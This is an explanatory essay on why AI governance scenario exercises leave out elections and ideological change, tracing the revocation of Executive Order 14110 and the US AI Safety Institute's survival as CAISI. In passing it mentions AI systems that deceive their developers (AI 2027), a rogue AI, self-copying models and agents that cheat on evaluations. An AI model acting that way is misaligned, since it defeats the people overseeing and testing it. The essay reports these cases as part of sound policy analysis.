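# Political turnover as a missing variable in tests of AI governance goals

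## What makes an AI governance goal robust, and what counts as political turnover?

AI governance is the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of its planning concerns AI systems more capable than present ones, and nobody can forecast well when those will arrive or how dangerous they will be. Planners therefore often test a goal against several possible futures and keep it if it still makes sense in most of them. The main goals of 2023 included a US government institute to test AI models for dangers, a requirement that companies report their largest training runs (the long computations that produce a model), and public promises about safety from the leading companies. In January 2025 a new US president revoked the executive order central to the previous administration's AI policy.

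The planners usually tested goals against futures that differed in how fast AI advances and how hard it is to make safe, but seldom in who governs. Political turnover is a change in who governs or in what those in power want, whether through an election, a reshuffle, the collapse of a government or a change of mind in office.

### Intermediate goals and the scenario test

*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, uses a working definition of "intermediate goal": any aim more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. The think tank compares this to wanting a better or cheaper malaria vaccine, which people value for what it leads to but can plan for in a way that they cannot plan for "better health". It contacted 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 responded. The researchers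 asked how respondents would feel about funding each of 53 such goals. They also asked for each person's "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity might manage very powerful AI with lasting good results.

It is uncertain whether achieving the nearer aim would advance the farther one. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the survey, had described this difficulty in late 2020 in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. It did not know whether tighter regulation in the US and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by favouring AI development in countries with laxer standards. It called this kind of doubt "sign uncertainty", meaning that achieving the goal might turn out to be good or bad. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units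 of harm lowers that to 40 − 20 = 20 units, so each expected unit of benefit costs $50,000 instead of $25,000.

One response is to plan for several possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends this because neither AI experts nor practised forecasters have predicted AI reliably. Planners pick a few features of the world that matter greatly and are hard to predict (critical uncertainties), give each a few possible values, and combine them. Two features with two values each produce four futures. Planners need to consider features in combination because they interact. For example, a later arrival of powerful AI may look safer based on timing alone, but an earlier arrival might be better if the safety problem turns out to be easy.

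Here is such a grid for a government safety institute. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend it to pursue.

| | Alignment proves easy | Alignment proves hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | Criminals and hostile states soon have capable tools; the institute's tests tell officials which models help with weapons or hacking | Officials have little time to learn; the institute already employs people who can recognise deceptive or uncontrollable behaviour |
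| Slow progress | The institute has years to turn its tests into standards that companies and buyers can use | Testing methods mature alongside the research, and lawmakers can rest later rules on them |

The institute helps in all four cells. It may not be the best choice in any of them. With fast progress and hard alignment, for example, a halt to training might do more good. But a robust goal only has to perform acceptably across many possible futures.

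Published analyses are structured in much the same way. SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke's *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024) compares three broad strategies across different timelines and levels of alignment difficulty, and counts safety institutes and reporting requirements among the policies that governments were already adopting. It assumes that all three strategies are feasible in principle, though not equally easy, which is a reasonable way to isolate the effects of the two main variables. But the post appeared on 11 December 2024, five weeks after Donald Trump won an election in which he had promised to revoke the executive order behind the federal reporting requirement.

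If the government can also vary, each cell splits into one future where the government wants the institute and one where it does not, which makes eight futures. In the four with an unwilling government, the institute may close, lose its staff, or turn to other work. A planner who gives even odds to the two kinds of government, and counts the institute as worthless under the unwilling one, has to halve its expected value. Halving may not be enough, because ministers could keep the institute in name only, and companies could go on citing the approval of a body that no longer tests much. It would then again be uncertain whether the institute's value is positive or negative.

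The speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment change how valuable the institute's work is, but the government's attitude determines whether the work happens at all. This is true in all four technical futures, so planning for all four doesn't protect the institute from losing political support. The institute may still have been a good goal, but the planner has to ask in what form it could continue under people who never wanted it.

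### Four kinds of turnover

The most familiar kind of political turnover is a change of the party in power. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush, a Republican, ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked the younger Bush's order in January 2009. The last three presidents each acted within a month of taking office. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) presents this sequence as a standard example.

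A party's ideology can also change, and the party may then stay in power or return to it with different aims, so its label alone can mislead anyone trying to predict its policies. Republican presidents negotiated free-trade agreements for decades, but Trump, also a Republican, withdrew the United States from the Trans-Pacific Partnership in his first week in office in 2017.

Personnel can change while party and doctrine stay the same. This matters most when a policy leaves much to the judgement of a few people. In January 2025, Trump assigned the review of his predecessor's AI measures to his assistant for science and technology, his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, and his national security adviser. Different people in those posts might have interpreted the same instruction differently.

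A leader can also reverse his own policy. Obama did so in a small way in 2015, when he revoked his 2009 order on federal energy use. He replaced it with a broader climate order, so a reversal does not always weaken the policy. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an introduction for Congress, uses the case to show that presidents revoke their own orders as well as their predecessors'.

These kinds of turnover overlap, as in January 2025, which brought both a new party and new people. They are still worth separating because they come with different amounts of warning. An American election has a fixed date, unlike a resignation or a change of mind.

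### Who can undo what

How much a change of government destroys depends partly on the legal form of the measure.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has the force of law if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated, and it stays in effect after the president leaves office. But as Richards explains, any sitting president can normally revoke it immediately, for any reason, without the approval of Congress or the courts. Congress can prevent this by writing the order's terms into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. Congress seldom cancels an order, since a president who supports the order can veto the bill. By one count that Richards cites, Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

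Agency rules are harder to remove. An agency makes a rule under power from Congress and must usually publish a proposal, take and consider public comments, and publish the final text. The law counts repeal as rulemaking too, so a new administration has to follow the same steps to remove a rule. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration* puts the usual time for this process at around a year.

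There are quicker ways to stop or undo a rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes how new presidents freeze unfinished rules in their first days, and how Congress can strike down a recent rule by a fast-track resolution under the Congressional Review Act. The president must sign the resolution, and the agency may not then issue a rule that is "substantially the same". Davis Noll and Revesz, in *Presidential Transitions*, judge that the first Trump administration was unusually aggressive in using these resolutions, suspending final rules, and asking courts to pause pending cases. Agency guidance, which tells people how an agency reads the law or plans to act, has much less protection, since the agency can generally withdraw it without taking comments.

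Only a later statute can repeal a statute. The later one must pass both houses of Congress and then get either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can also leave a law in place but refuse to fund the work under it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to keep. The company can drop it without following any procedure. A new government has nothing to revoke, though it can stop asking whether the company is keeping the promise.

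| Instrument | Who can undo it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The sitting president, alone | A new order, effective at once |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress with the president | Notice and comment, typically about a year; or a fast-track resolution for recent rules |
| Statute | Congress, with the president or over a veto | A new statute |
| Voluntary commitment | Each company, for itself | Stopping |

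A small example shows the difference between the first and third rows. In January 2021, Congress enacted a legal definition of "artificial intelligence". Joe Biden used it in his 2023 executive order on AI, and Trump used it in the January 2025 order that began dismantling Biden's policy.

### From Executive Order 14110 to Executive Order 14179

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists eight principles. The first is that AI must be safe and secure. Under the order, this requires standardised evaluations and ways to reduce risks before systems are used. The others concern competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI and leadership abroad. The order also required developers of certain powerful models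 to report to the government. By the end of 2024, according to the law firm Wiley's note *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), the Biden administration reported that agencies had met their goals under the order, apart from a few deadlines that fell in 2025. Much of what the order started therefore existed independently of it by the time Trump took office.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, by Executive Order 14148. Biden's order is item (ggg) on the list in the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons given at the head of that list concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and do not mention AI. Trump later put the total revoked at 78 orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.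 But two of Biden's other orders, issued in January 2025 on AI infrastructure and on cybersecurity, were still in force, as Wiley's lawyers pointed out two days after the revocation.

Executive Order 14179 followed on 23 January, after Order 14148 had already revoked the Biden order. Trump confirmed that Order 14148 was the revoking order in his letter of 17 March 2025 to the Speaker of the House, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The White House had announced that Order 14179 revoked the Biden order, and some law-firm notes also give the wrong number for the revoking order.

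The second order went further. In section 5, Trump told the three officials to review all policies, directives, regulations, orders and other actions that agencies had taken under Order 14110, and to identify any that conflicted with or obstructed a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules permitted in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The three officials also had 180 days to write an action plan, which Trump announced on 23 July 2025 (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026, *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*).

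Section 5 therefore allowed a Biden-era measure to stay if the reviewers thought it served American dominance, or at least did not hinder it.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025) gave the administration's reasons for revoking Biden's order. It argued that the order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI", and that the burden on companies would stifle innovation and threaten the country's technological lead. It added that AI systems must be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". None of these reasons depends on how fast AI is advancing or how hard alignment is, so a planner could have judged both correctly and still not have foreseen the revocation.

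### What survives

Four questions give a more precise picture of what happened to a measure after turnover than asking only whether the new government abolished it. Does the body or programme keep its name? Does anyone still perform its function? Does some legal authority still in force permit or require the work? Do the money, staff and access to the AI models remain?

The answers can differ for the same policy. In January 2009 Obama signed an order that his administration presented as the first step in closing the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay. The authority was there but the function never followed, and the Congressional Research Service still described the facility as open in 2024. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt provided by order for a legal examining unit in the civil service. The authority lasted but the resources did not, and more than sixty years later Congress was still forbidding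 any spending on the unit.

Of the four, function matters most to a planner. The safety institute was included in the grid because it tested models, so a body that tests them under another name serves the same purpose. But the other answers help a planner judge how long the function will last, since work without legal authority or a budget depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge at the time.

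By the end of January 2025, Order 14110 no longer existed under that name and gave nobody legal authority. The revocation did not in itself take money or staff from any agency. It was unclear whether the order's function would survive. *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*, written by lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth for the National Law Review, says that agencies and companies had already begun many actions under the order and that it was unclear which of them should stop. It was also unclear, according to the article, whether the revocation would affect final rules based partly on the order, such as the health department's rule on the transparency of algorithms.

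## Why do AI scenario exercises rarely include elections and changes of ideology?

Scenario designers have to choose which features of the world vary between futures, and that choice determines which dangers a plan is tested against. A plan that depends on a friendly government can pass every test if the government is equally friendly in every future.

### What the exercises vary

Two of the exercises come from Britain's Government Office for Science. Officials wrote *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023, in time for that November's international summit on AI safety, and released it in April 2025. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updated it in June 2026. Both give government departments a common set of scenarios for 2030 against which to test their policies.

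Academics have built larger sets of scenarios. Hua and Belfield (2023) asked how well the European Union could enforce its competition law as AI develops. They used five variables: which input matters most to AI progress, how fast progress is, how capable the systems are, how many actors are in the lead, and what kind of actors they are and how they relate to each other. Four of the variables have three values and the last has six, which gives 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues (2023) used 14 variables with a total of 47 values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Convergence Analysis sets out both lists in its review of scenario methods. Kilian's list includes the international bodies in place when advanced AI arrives, the degree of coordination among companies, and the region of the world that leads. Neither list includes who governs any country.

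The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, instead tells five stories in *The future of AI*, each with two endings. The two key variables are whether AI research speeds itself up or reaches a plateau, and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. The Centre also considered other factors. To arrive at the stories, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025, *Advanced AI*) consulted experts, systematically listed parameters, and examined how the parameters' values might combine.

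Two American works from 2025 take other forms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI: an internationally coordinated halt, a US national project, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, tells a single story with dated events and two endings, which depend on whether the leading company's AI is slowed down after signs that it is deceiving its developers.

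| Exercise | Date | What differs between the futures | Domestic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, first set | Written 2023, released April 2025 | Capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; geopolitical context | Background: elections as targets of AI misuse |
| Government Office for Science, update | June 2026 | Capability; distribution and model access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | Background: US policy shift in the introduction, populist parties in two stories |
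| Hua and Belfield | 2023 | Key inputs; speed; capability; number of actors; their nature and relationship | Absent |
| Kilian and colleagues | 2023 | 14 variables, including international and corporate governance | Absent |
| Centre for Future Generations | July 2025 | Speed of progress; concentration of control | Background: new presidents in some stories |
| Barnett and Scher | 2025 | How governments respond to advanced AI | Government strategy is the dimension; who governs is not |
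| Kokotajlo and colleagues | 2025 | Whether to slow down | Background: the president and his advisers are characters |

Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, has taken part in similar work, co-hosting a workshop with a Canadian think tank. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *AI National Security Scenarios* starts from possible developments in AI and explores what they could mean for national and global security.

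Elections appear in these works mostly as something that AI affects. The British officials wrote in 2023 that AI misuse would probably feature prominently in future elections and might damage trust in institutions. In "Slow Burn", one of the 2026 stories, hostile states use AI agents to talk to voters online and sway them. Neither passage mentions the possibility that voters could elect a government with a different AI policy.

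The Centre for Future Generations' stories include new presidents, but the change of president makes little difference to the plot. In "Diplomacy", a rogue AI system alarms the public in late 2027, and the US president asks companies to pause. In February 2029 another company calls for a ban on more powerful models, and the president convenes an advisory council. A president elected in November 2028 would have taken office only weeks earlier, but the story doesn't mention this. In one of its endings, a "newly elected" president appears in the spring of 2030, almost a year and a half after the last presidential election.

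"Big AI" has a clearer example. In one of its endings, a president issues an executive order that stops cloud companies from hosting the largest training runs for openly released models. Europe objects, American companies suspend their services there, and relations collapse. The story ends in late 2028, a few weeks before a newly elected president could revoke the order.

### How the British officials chose their futures

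The Office describes its method in enough detail to show where political change dropped out.

The officials used desk research and workshops to identify 27 uncertainties about AI, and more than 70 experts contributed over the course of the project. None of the uncertainties concerned who would govern Britain, the United States or any other country, or what those people would want. The officials grouped the 27 under five headings, which they called critical uncertainties. The geopolitics heading covered international cooperation on AI, cooperation on other global issues such as climate change, the level of conflict in the world, and reliance on global supply chains. The heading on the use of AI covered public sentiment and the public's involvement in decisions about the technology.

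The officials then turned each heading into an axis with two extreme outcomes for 2030. On the geopolitical axis, countries either share resources and align their rules, or withhold resources and regulate in different directions. The officials conceded that two outcomes per axis was unrealistically simple, but they needed to limit the number of combinations. Five axes with two outcomes each make 2⁵ = 32 possible futures.

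To reduce the 32 combinations, the officials used morphological analysis, a way of checking which values of different variables could plausibly occur together. They compared every outcome with every outcome on the other axes, which takes 40 comparisons. Experts thought, for instance, that very capable AI fitted well with low cooperation, since it might set off an arms race. The officials discarded the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on those, and the officials chose five that they considered diverse and interesting enough.

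The last step was to write the stories. Each has a score from 1 to 5 on every axis. "AI Disappoints", for example, scores 1 for capability, 1 for access, 4 for safety, 2 for use and 3 for global cooperation. Each story also describes the wider world in 2030 under four headings: social, economic, technological and environmental. Specialists in this kind of work often use a checklist called PESTLE, which adds two more, political and legal.

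Political change was missing from the long list, and no later step could add it. The analysis only combines and removes items already on the list, and the experts could vote only on the futures they were given.

The 2026 update was an opportunity to add political turnover. In the introduction, the officials observed that US policy had moved from prioritising safety to a "growth-first" and unregulated approach. They rewrote all the evidence behind the critical uncertainties but kept the uncertainties broadly the same, because they judged that these still captured the main questions about AI's future. After comments from peer reviewers, they made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, moved constraints on AI development under capability, and changed four titles. Six uncertainties with two outcomes each would make 64 combinations, but the officials did not report a new count. They also rewrote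 the existing stories and replaced one with a more hopeful one.

An annex divides the six headings into 28 narrower questions. The closest to domestic politics are about public sentiment, institutional barriers to replacing workers, and international cooperation. None of the 28 is about who governs. Populist parties campaign against AI in two of the five stories. In one of these, "Transformation Economy", unemployment has reached recession levels and AI has become the decisive political issue by 2030. Britain has to hold a general election by August 2029, but the story does not include the result.

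Other departments reuse the list. The Department of Health and Social Care built its own exercise on the 2026 scenarios, treating high AI capability as given and reinterpreting the other uncertainties for hospitals and social care. The Government Office for Science hopes the whole of government will use its scenarios as a shared baseline. If that happens, whatever they omit could also be missing from much of British planning.

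### The reasons that designers give

The Office states that its scenarios contain no new British government policies, because departments will use them to test such policies. A scenario that already included a licensing law, for example, would be a poor test of whether Britain needs one. In the 2023 set, officials called this approach "policy off", though they accepted that nobody could expect the government to do nothing until 2030.

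The Office has a good reason for leaving out British policy, but that reason does not apply to American policy, which its stories include. In "Take-Off", the most extreme of the 2026 stories, the leading American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government, which gets the best systems before anyone else. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", Washington uses various policies to steer the companies but has not taken them over. The US government's behaviour varies with how powerful AI has become, and the stories do not link it to a change of president. The officials could have added an American political variable without breaking their own rule.

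Even for Britain, the rule covers less than it appears to. Suppose a department is testing a plan to inspect AI companies every year until 2035. It can add the plan to all five scenarios and ask whether the inspectors would keep up with the technology. It also needs to know whether the inspections would continue under ministers who thought them a waste of money. Those ministers' attitude is a condition outside the plan, like the price of computer chips.

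The Office nearly addresses this problem in its list of limitations. It warns that public trust might be one of the most important influences on how widely people adopt AI, particularly if it leads to major government intervention, but says that such intervention is out of scope.

Designers also openly discuss the number of combinations as a constraint. Adding a variable with two values doubles that number. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for straightforward reasoning at around four to six variables, depending on how many values each can take. A variable for a willing or unwilling government would raise Hua and Belfield's total from 486 combinations to 972, and Kilian and colleagues' from about 15 million to about 30 million.

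These figures make adding a variable look like more work than it is. Hua and Belfield assessed competition law against each variable separately, not against all 486 futures, so they looked at 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 values. A political variable would have raised that to 20. In the British method, a sixth axis adds 20 comparisons to the original 40. Kilian and colleagues asked experts to forecast each variable, then used a computational method to find four scenarios that captured clusters in the answers, so another variable would mostly have meant more questions for the experts.

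The limit explains why exercises have few variables, but not why designers pick the ones they do. When the British officials added a sixth uncertainty in 2026, they chose labour displacement, which they had previously treated as part of adoption. They had sensible grounds for this, since AI could be widely used without destroying many jobs. But they could have chosen political turnover instead, and they had just described a large change in American policy.

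The officials also admit that they prepared the 2023 set quickly for the summit and may have missed some evidence or perspectives. Haste may explain some of the gaps in that set, but it is a much weaker excuse for gaps in the update, which came more than two years later and after a change of US administration.

### Explanations that rest on inference

None of the reasons above is specific to elections. The other common explanations are guesses about motives based on reading the exercises, and some are more plausible than others.

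One reason is that planners see politics as something to influence. People who work on AI governance generally want governments to behave differently, so they may find it unnatural to treat a government's attitude as a fixed condition. There is plenty of evidence for the habit itself, including a review by Convergence Analysis. The review describes variables ranging from rigid features of the world to the status of policy agendas that people are actively pursuing, and points out that what is fixed for one actor may be something another can change. By that standard, the result of a US presidential election is fixed for almost everyone who plans AI governance. Yet the review also discusses broad plans for a good outcome, which Räuker and Aird, who ran the Rethink Priorities survey, had sorted into five types. It counts strong international regulation as a guide to action across scenarios, unlike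 plans that work only if the technical safety problem is easy. Regulation can guide action in every scenario only if the main governments don't refuse to regulate in any of them.

The British officials treated global cooperation, their one political variable, both as a condition that a British department has to live with and as something it can influence. In the 2023 set, cooperation is an axis. It is also on the officials' list of "low regret" actions, which are worth taking whatever happens, and in one scenario after another they advise policymakers to foster it. Britain can do something to encourage cooperation, but a department that reads this advice might forget that in some of the scenarios other governments will not want to cooperate.

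The think tanks write for governments too. The Centre for Future Generations designed its scenarios to be as relevant as possible to policymakers, and Özcan and colleagues justify the work on the grounds that policy decisions made now will shape the results for decades, which is true of decisions that later governments leave in place. A writer who addresses "the government" as a single reader with lasting aims has little reason to ask what happens when it loses an election. This explanation fits more entries in the table than any other, because it applies to officials, academics and think tanks. Still, nobody has shown that writing for governments in this way caused the omission.

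In the stories, too, political change is mostly a reaction to AI. A rogue system frightens the public and the president changes course, or unemployment rises and populist parties take up the issue. These reactions are plausible, but the stories leave out political change that has other causes. After returning to office, for example, Trump revoked Biden's AI order as part of a list whose stated reasons did not mention AI. A planner who lets politics change only after AI does something dramatic cannot represent an election that is decided by inflation or immigration and changes AI policy as a side effect.

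Impartiality may explain why the British scenarios omit political turnover, but this is a guess, because the Office does not list it among its principles for scenarios. Civil servants have to serve whichever party wins, and newspapers would certainly notice an official report in which the opposition took power and closed the government's AI institute. The 2026 report opens with a notice that it is not a statement of policy, and it does not name its populist parties. But impartiality cannot explain why Hua and Belfield, Kilian and colleagues, and the Centre for Future Generations did not make domestic politics a main variable, since none of them owed British ministers that duty. Even impartial officials can vary what a government wants without mentioning a party.

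Technical backgrounds alone probably don't explain why these exercises leave out elections, because some of the people involved clearly knew that governments fall. The 16 outside experts whom the Office thanked in 2026 include people from Google DeepMind and IBM, several computer scientists and a chemist. They also include economists, researchers on AI governance, and a member of the Tony Blair Institute, which a former prime minister founded. Thirteen government bodies, including the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, sent people to the workshops. The Centre for Future Generations thanked someone who had worked in the European Parliament, and Hua and Belfield were writing about competition law. Too few of these people may study elections or parties, but a list of affiliations can't settle that.

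Two of the experts whom the Office thanked, Hamish Hobbs and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also advised the Centre for Future Generations. So did *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, and two people who had worked at Convergence Analysis. A fairly small group of people read and comment on each other's work, so a set of variables that one team finds useful can easily become the usual set. The exercises are therefore not independent judgements that political turnover is unimportant.

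Some planners may think that political changes are too brief to matter because the next government will reverse them. There is a hint of this view in the 2023 set, where officials write that the United States "briefly" left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020 and returned in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on 20 January 2025, three months before the British government published that sentence. None of the exercises includes this argument explicitly. It would be a weak argument for a story that ends in 2030, since a four-year presidential term covers more than half of the time from 2023 to 2030. A short interruption can also do lasting harm if a team breaks up during it.

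### Does "global cooperation" already cover politics?

Someone could reasonably object that the exercises already include politics under other names. Barnett and Scher sort their four futures by what governments decide to do about AI, so a planner could use them to test how a goal that depends on official support would fare under an unwilling government, whatever made it unwilling. But sorting by strategy does not by itself show how a country might move from one strategy to another after an election, or how long it would stay there.

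The stronger case concerns the British axis for global cooperation. A change of president in Washington matters to a British department largely because it changes what the United States will share, sign or enforce. In one such effect, recorded in the 2026 evidence annex, the United States declined to sign the joint principles of the 2025 global AI summit. Britain was the only other participant to decline. A department that has tested its plans against low cooperation has prepared for some of what a hostile or indifferent American government might do, without having to predict who would win the election.

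But much AI governance happens inside one country. A government can close its testing body, or stop requiring companies to report their training runs, without any change in its relations with other countries. The cooperation score could stay at 3 while a goal that a planner had worked on for years disappeared.

Governments can also cooperate to weaken safety rules. According to the 2026 annex, the United States has been forming bilateral technology alliances while favouring private-sector innovation. Two governments that agree to remove their safety rules have aligned their regulations, so in that respect they move towards the high end of the 2023 axis. The method makes such a future easy to overlook. In 2023 the experts judged that high cooperation fitted best with safer AI, and in 2026 the Office likewise linked higher cooperation with higher security. Those expectations are reasonable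 for governments that care about safety. But officials looking for coherent combinations would have found close cooperation with neglected safety odd, even though two like-minded governments could bring it about.

The scores in the 2023 set had a limited range as well. Global cooperation scores 1 in two of the five stories, 2 in another two, and 3 in "AI Disappoints". A department using that set could test its plans against poor or middling cooperation, but not against cooperation that began well and then broke down, because no story had a high level of cooperation. The update has one story with a score of 5, "Augmented Growth", where allies agree on safety standards after a series of dangerous incidents. The story's outlook to 2040 includes a warning that countries may be hard to hold to those standards, but it leaves out the possibility that one of the allies might elect a government that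 wants to leave the agreement.

The right response to a low score also depends on its cause, which the score does not show. In "Open Frontier", conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips and the world splits largely into American and Chinese spheres. A British department can do little about that except find other suppliers and strengthen its defences. If cooperation is low because a new US administration has lost interest, the American engineers and officials who did the work may still be in their jobs, some members of Congress may still support it, and the administration may change its mind. In that case, the department would have good reason to stay in touch with these people.

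## What happened to the US AI Safety Institute?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) outlasted the executive order it existed to carry out. Since January 2025 it has been renamed twice, had its mandate rewritten and had at least three leaders, while its staff have continued to test AI models. Whether that counts as survival depends on what a planner in 2023 wanted the institute to do.

### An institute without a law

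On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department announced that it would create the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. According to the announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), the institute would help the department carry out its responsibilities under the order, particularly by evaluating the most advanced models.

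The order therefore gave the institute its assignment, but the department set up the institute itself, at Biden's direction. The institute did not need to compel companies to do its work, because it wrote voluntary guidance and tested models that companies agreed to hand over. NIST had developed standards for industry long before the order and could continue without it. When Trump revoked the order, the institute lost its assignment but did not have to close.

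One weakness of the US AI Safety Institute was that Congress had never authorised or funded it, as Reich (2025) explained in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, worked at the institute from April 2024 to January 2025. He described its money as "couch change" from its parent department's budget, which kept the staff very small. He was about the fifth person to join, and he said one of his main qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because he was on loan from Stanford.

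Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024. She came from the White House, where she had helped design the order. That August the institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements covered how the testers would get access to new models and when they would share their findings. By the order's first anniversary, the U.S. Department of Commerce had also assembled an AI safety consortium of about 280 members.

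Reich thought companies had selfish reasons to take part. They could say that someone outside the company had tested their models, and this testing might help protect them from liability if something went badly wrong. He also worried that people would mistake the institute for a certification agency. Its staff kept repeating that they tested for a few specific dangers and could not vouch for a model's safety in general.

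### How it got through 2025

As far as Reich knew in March 2025, no company had withdrawn from the testing and most of the staff hired under Biden were still there. Kelly and a few others had left by choice. Reich thought the institute's focus on national security helped protect it, because the new administration would also want to know whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

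The institute had no part in the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Later that month, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) covered the alarm over reported cuts at NIST. Reich saw no deliberate plan to close the institute, but he feared that the administration would wreck it by accident while dismissing probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires, across the government. The institute had done nearly all its hiring in the previous year, so such a cut could have emptied it.

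The institute narrowly escaped large cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. A draft press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before, including its international work. When the article appeared in May 2025, the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the name, but in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

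Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint did not fit the institute well, because the institute had no power to regulate anyone and its standards were voluntary. Lutnick also promised that CAISI would evaluate commercial systems and make sure they met national security standards, which was close to what the institute had already been doing.

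Observers at the time mostly stressed continuity. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's main role as more or less unchanged. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, credits bipartisan support with preserving its core mission.

### The old mandate and the new one

In autumn 2026 the body changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The body's tasks are much the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025.

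The table compares the newer tasks with the original ones. The original tasks come from the founding announcement, Reich, and the plan that the U.S. Department of Commerce published in May 2024 with *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The newer tasks come from NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

| Task | AISI, 2023–24 | CAISI and CAISSI, from 2025 |
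|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards for the safety, security and testing of models; guidelines on reducing risks | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Testing American models | Voluntary access before release; tests for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers, and for models that copy themselves without human help | Voluntary agreements; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
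| Testing foreign models | Not a listed task | Capabilities and adoption of rival systems; hidden backdoors and foreign influence |
| AI-generated content | Standards for showing where content came from | Not a listed task |
| Research | Advancing the science of AI safety; test environments for outside researchers | Joint research with industry on using and securing commercial systems |
| Other agencies | Coordination across government | Coordination with named defence, energy, security and intelligence bodies |
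| Work abroad | Common practice with allied institutes | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; US dominance of standards |

The institute's international task changed most. Its founders wanted governments to test AI in similar ways, but the administration told CAISI to protect American companies from foreign rules. CAISI's work on Chinese models was also new, and gave it a purpose the administration valued.

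The change to the testing of American models is smaller but matters more for safety. In 2024 the institute planned to look for "potential and emerging risks". The newer mandate focuses on demonstrable risks, and its examples do not include models that deceive their operators or escape their control. The words "such as" leave room for research on deception and loss of control, and CAISI's website has a research post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. But an official could more easily cite the mandate to justify ending such research than to justify continuing it.

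### More testing, less publishing

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities, bringing the total to five companies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and carry out related research. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

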